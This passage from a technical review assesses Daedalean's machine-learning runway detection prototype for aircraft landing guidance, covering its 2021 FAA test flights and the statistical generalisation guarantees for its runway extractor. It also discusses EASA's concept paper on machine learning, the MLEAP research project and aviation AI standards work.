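Daedalean demonstrated the prototype to the FAA on 31 March 2021, on two flights in a Cessna 182. The aircraft made 18 approaches in total, plus a final landing on each flight. Seven of the approaches were to two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the training data.

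The system worked well on two of the four approaches to the first Vero Beach runway. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. It performed well on all three approaches to the second runway, despite severe sun glare.

During two other approaches, the pilot made sharp turns to test the system, which lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The FAA pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could still see. The last landing took place in low light, well outside the system's intended conditions.

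Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. AVweb (2022), summarising Daedalean's press release, reported that the flights showed "robust performance". Both descriptions are fair for a prototype, but 18 approaches are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the two approaches without guidance count as failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 31%. Even with no failures, it would have been 15%. These limits also assume that the 18 approaches were independent samples of normal use, but the team deliberately included stress tests.

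GPS provided the reference for the aircraft's position, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the flights could not measure position errors much smaller than that.

### How much of the operating space the data cover

Balduzzi and colleagues checked their data by dividing each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one training or validation image. Many of the empty cells correspond to positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway.

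This coverage ratio is easy to calculate but sets a low standard, because one image is enough to count a cell as filled. The ratio also depends on cell size. With 20 intervals per parameter, there would be 8,000 cells, and a smaller share of them would be filled.

The ratio for position does not include weather or surroundings. Separate plots showed that the team needed more images of runways in bad weather, runways wider than 50 metres and runways in deserts. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their data were "not complete enough", as they had expected for a project of this size.

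They did not check whether conditions occur as often in the data as they do in service, a harder test that they left to a future production system. The generalisation bound depends on this match, which even a full grid of 1,000 cells would not have shown.

### The guarantee for the runway extractor

The project's worked example of a generalisation guarantee concerns the extractor's six estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues divide the error in each estimate by the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. They then calculate ranges for the mean and standard deviation of these normalised errors over all images from the same distribution.

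| Estimated quantity | Observed mean | Range for the true mean | Observed standard deviation | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
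| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Distance to threshold | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

The range for the mean comes from a standard result about Gaussian errors. If n errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true mean − observed mean| ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, and √2·erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ. Balduzzi and colleagues set δ to 10^−7 divided by 12, so that the union bound covers all the ranges together. This gives about 5.8 standard deviations. They assume σ is below 5 and n is one million, which gives 5.8 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.029. Adding and subtracting 0.029 gives the ranges for the mean in the table.

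This is an ordinary confidence interval for a network fixed in advance, and so belongs with the test-set bounds.

If the assumptions hold, the table shows that the network's estimates have little systematic bias relative to its stated uncertainty, and that the network tends to overstate that uncertainty, since all the standard deviations are below 1. Both facts are useful to whoever designs the filter, but they do not limit the error in pixels, degrees or metres. A network that always reported an enormous uncertainty would have tiny normalised errors but be useless for landing.

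The units themselves are unclear. The original table labels its columns in pixels and degrees, while the accompanying text describes the values as unitless.

### A million images that nobody collected

The observed values came from the validation images, but the test set of one million images was hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues say they assumed "optimistically" that it would produce the same results. Collecting and labelling it would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, plus about six weeks of work for 20 annotators.

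The validation sets with unseen approaches and runways held about 8,000 images in total. With that number, the formula gives a margin of 0.32 instead of 0.029. Assuming less cautiously that σ is below 1 would reduce the margin to 0.064. The missing images are therefore not the most serious problem with the guarantee.

A more serious limitation is that the team left a runway out of the calculation. The network's errors on it had a clear bias, probably because the training data lacked similar examples, and including them would have skewed the later simulation. The remaining results cannot support a claim about new runways in general, because a new runway may resemble the one the team removed. Data from 14 airports also cannot show that such runways are rare. Even if the network had never seen any of the 14 and had shown no bias at any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of airports with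 such a bias would be 19%.

The Gaussian assumption matters most for large errors, which are the dangerous ones. For the distance to the threshold, the least favourable values in the table are a mean of −0.139 and a standard deviation of 0.863. With these values, a normalised error larger than 4 occurs on about five images in a million if the errors are Gaussian. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that such errors occur on at most 4.8% of images, a limit about 10,000 times the Gaussian rate.

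Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors fit a Gaussian distribution well overall, with deviations mostly at the extremes. A team with a million independent images could count the large errors directly instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution. If it found none above 4, the zero-failure rule would put an upper bound of three in a million on the rate of such errors.

The δ of one in ten million makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the chance that one of these assumptions is wrong is far larger.

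### Errors that last for seconds

The guarantee also assumes that video frames are independent, but the team's own measurements show that they are not. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how long errors persist during an approach, using the integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly how far apart two frames must be to count as separate observations. For the five quantities they list, it ranged from 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, or 16 to 21 frames.

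A million consecutive frames would therefore be equivalent to only about 50,000 to 60,000 independent ones. The margin for the horizontal position of the vanishing point would grow from 0.029 to about 0.12.

Even this correction is too small, because the calculation first subtracts each approach's average error and so misses any bias that lasts the whole approach. The runway that the team left out had this kind of bias. Counting whole approaches would be safer. If each lasts about 90 seconds, 46 hours of video contain some 1,850 of them, and 1,850 independent approaches without a dangerous error would put an upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate per approach.

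Correlated errors also weaken the next stage of the safety argument. To study the complete system, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated approaches, added random errors with the distribution from the table, and passed the results through the Kalman filter. They present this as a faithful way to analyse performance without further flights. They show two sample approaches with 20 runs each, and say a full analysis would use many more.

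The simulation draws a fresh error for every frame, which may make smoothing look more effective than it is. Averaging 12 independent errors, which span two seconds of video, reduces their standard deviation by 71%. If the errors have a correlation time of three seconds and the correlation fades exponentially, averaging reduces the standard deviation by only about 18%. The filter is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also assumes that successive errors are independent.

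The calculation for the runway tracker also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 10% of frames and the tracker loses the runway after ten misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues put the probability of losing the runway during five minutes at 1.6 × 10^−7. But if the same number of misses came in runs of 12 frames, the tracker would lose the runway about 15 times in those five minutes.

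They acknowledge both problems and say a complete assessment would account for the correlations. Their figures are best read as a demonstration of the method, since they do not establish how safe the landing system is.

### The same network with and without a pilot

The required strength of the guarantee depends on the consequences of a network error. Balduzzi and colleagues classified the system's possible failures when it advises a pilot through a display and when it guides an autonomous landing. They included the autonomous case only as an example because it was outside the project's scope.

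| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, without warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |

Landing guidance requires assurance level C when a pilot is flying in clear daylight and level A, the strictest, when the aircraft is autonomous, even though the network and its error rate are the same. The pilot can look out of the window, notice that the guidance is wrong and land by eye. In an autonomous aircraft, undetected wrong guidance could end in a crash, so Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent monitor.

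The advisory case is therefore a sensible place to start, and a fairly loose bound may be enough for it. But the safety argument then depends on pilots noticing errors, and Balduzzi and colleagues recognise that wrong guidance may at first seem correct to the crew.

One such failure occurred during the second flight, when the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. Even a perfect bound for the runway extractor would not have covered this error, because the network did not cause it.

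### What EASA asks for

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). The first issue, from 2021, covered systems that assist people. The second adds "human-AI teaming", in which a system makes decisions automatically under human oversight. It leaves full autonomy for a later document.

The concept paper turns learning assurance into a set of objectives for applicants, adjusted to the risk of each application. EASA intends these objectives to address the main difficulties, including incomplete or unrepresentative data, the balance between overfitting and underfitting, and possible unintended behaviour by the model. Daedalean's landing system is one of the paper's worked examples.

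The paper is not a regulation, and EASA says that it does not yet amount to "definitive or detailed guidance", so it cannot by itself require a manufacturer to supply a training-set or test-set bound. But EASA can refer to it when formally reviewing a particular project, so an applicant may still have to show how well its network generalises.

The reports written with Daedalean have even less legal force. Cima and colleagues state that their conclusions are not binding advice and create no expectations about future certification. The FAA report includes a notice that it is not FAA policy.

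### What EASA's research project found

EASA put off specifying some of the acceptable methods until research could support them. Airbus Protect and the French organisations LNE and Numalis did much of that research in a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem et al., 2024) summarises the findings, which are the contractors' views and not EASA's.

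The project examined three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The collision-avoidance network has to reproduce existing lookup tables, so engineers know the correct answer for every entry and can check them all. They can't do this for a camera network, because no such table exists for pictures of damaged aircraft or runways.

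Galibert and colleagues updated the 2020 report's classification of generalisation bounds. They list misunderstanding such bounds as a common mistake in developing these systems. They also note that some norm-based measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, which agrees with the results of the large experiments described earlier.

Galibert and colleagues also identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, reviewed over 80 references, and tried the most promising methods. None of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors, which is a problem for test-set bounds as well. All the methods "remain fuzzy" in the information they provide and need expert interpretation, although the team still found them helpful for organising an assessment.

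This exposes the main weakness of the approach that EASA and Daedalean developed. The W-shaped process is meant to ensure that the data come from the conditions of use, and the bound assumes that they do. If experts can judge this match only roughly, the precise number that the bound produces is no more reliable than their judgement.

Supporters can reply that engineers also need judgement to certify ordinary software, and that the process at least makes them record the data, assumptions and tests behind a claim. That is a good argument for adopting the process, but it does not justify accepting a very small δ or a narrow range without scrutiny.

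### Standards and rules

An industry standard could settle which evidence is acceptable. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE merged their committees on aviation AI into a joint group, G-34/WG-114, with more than 500 members. In April 2021, the group published a review of where existing standards fall short. At the time of the FAA project, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the group's standard for developing and approving AI systems by the end of 2022. In March 2024, EASA still described this work as in progress.

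EASA planned to begin formal rulemaking based on the concept paper in the next phase of its AI programme. For a manufacturer applying under that guidance, the most defensible evidence is a test-set bound for the exact network that will fly, counting each whole approach as one sample and reporting results for new runways separately. A training-set bound can accompany it, but no published training-set bound is tight enough to replace the test.
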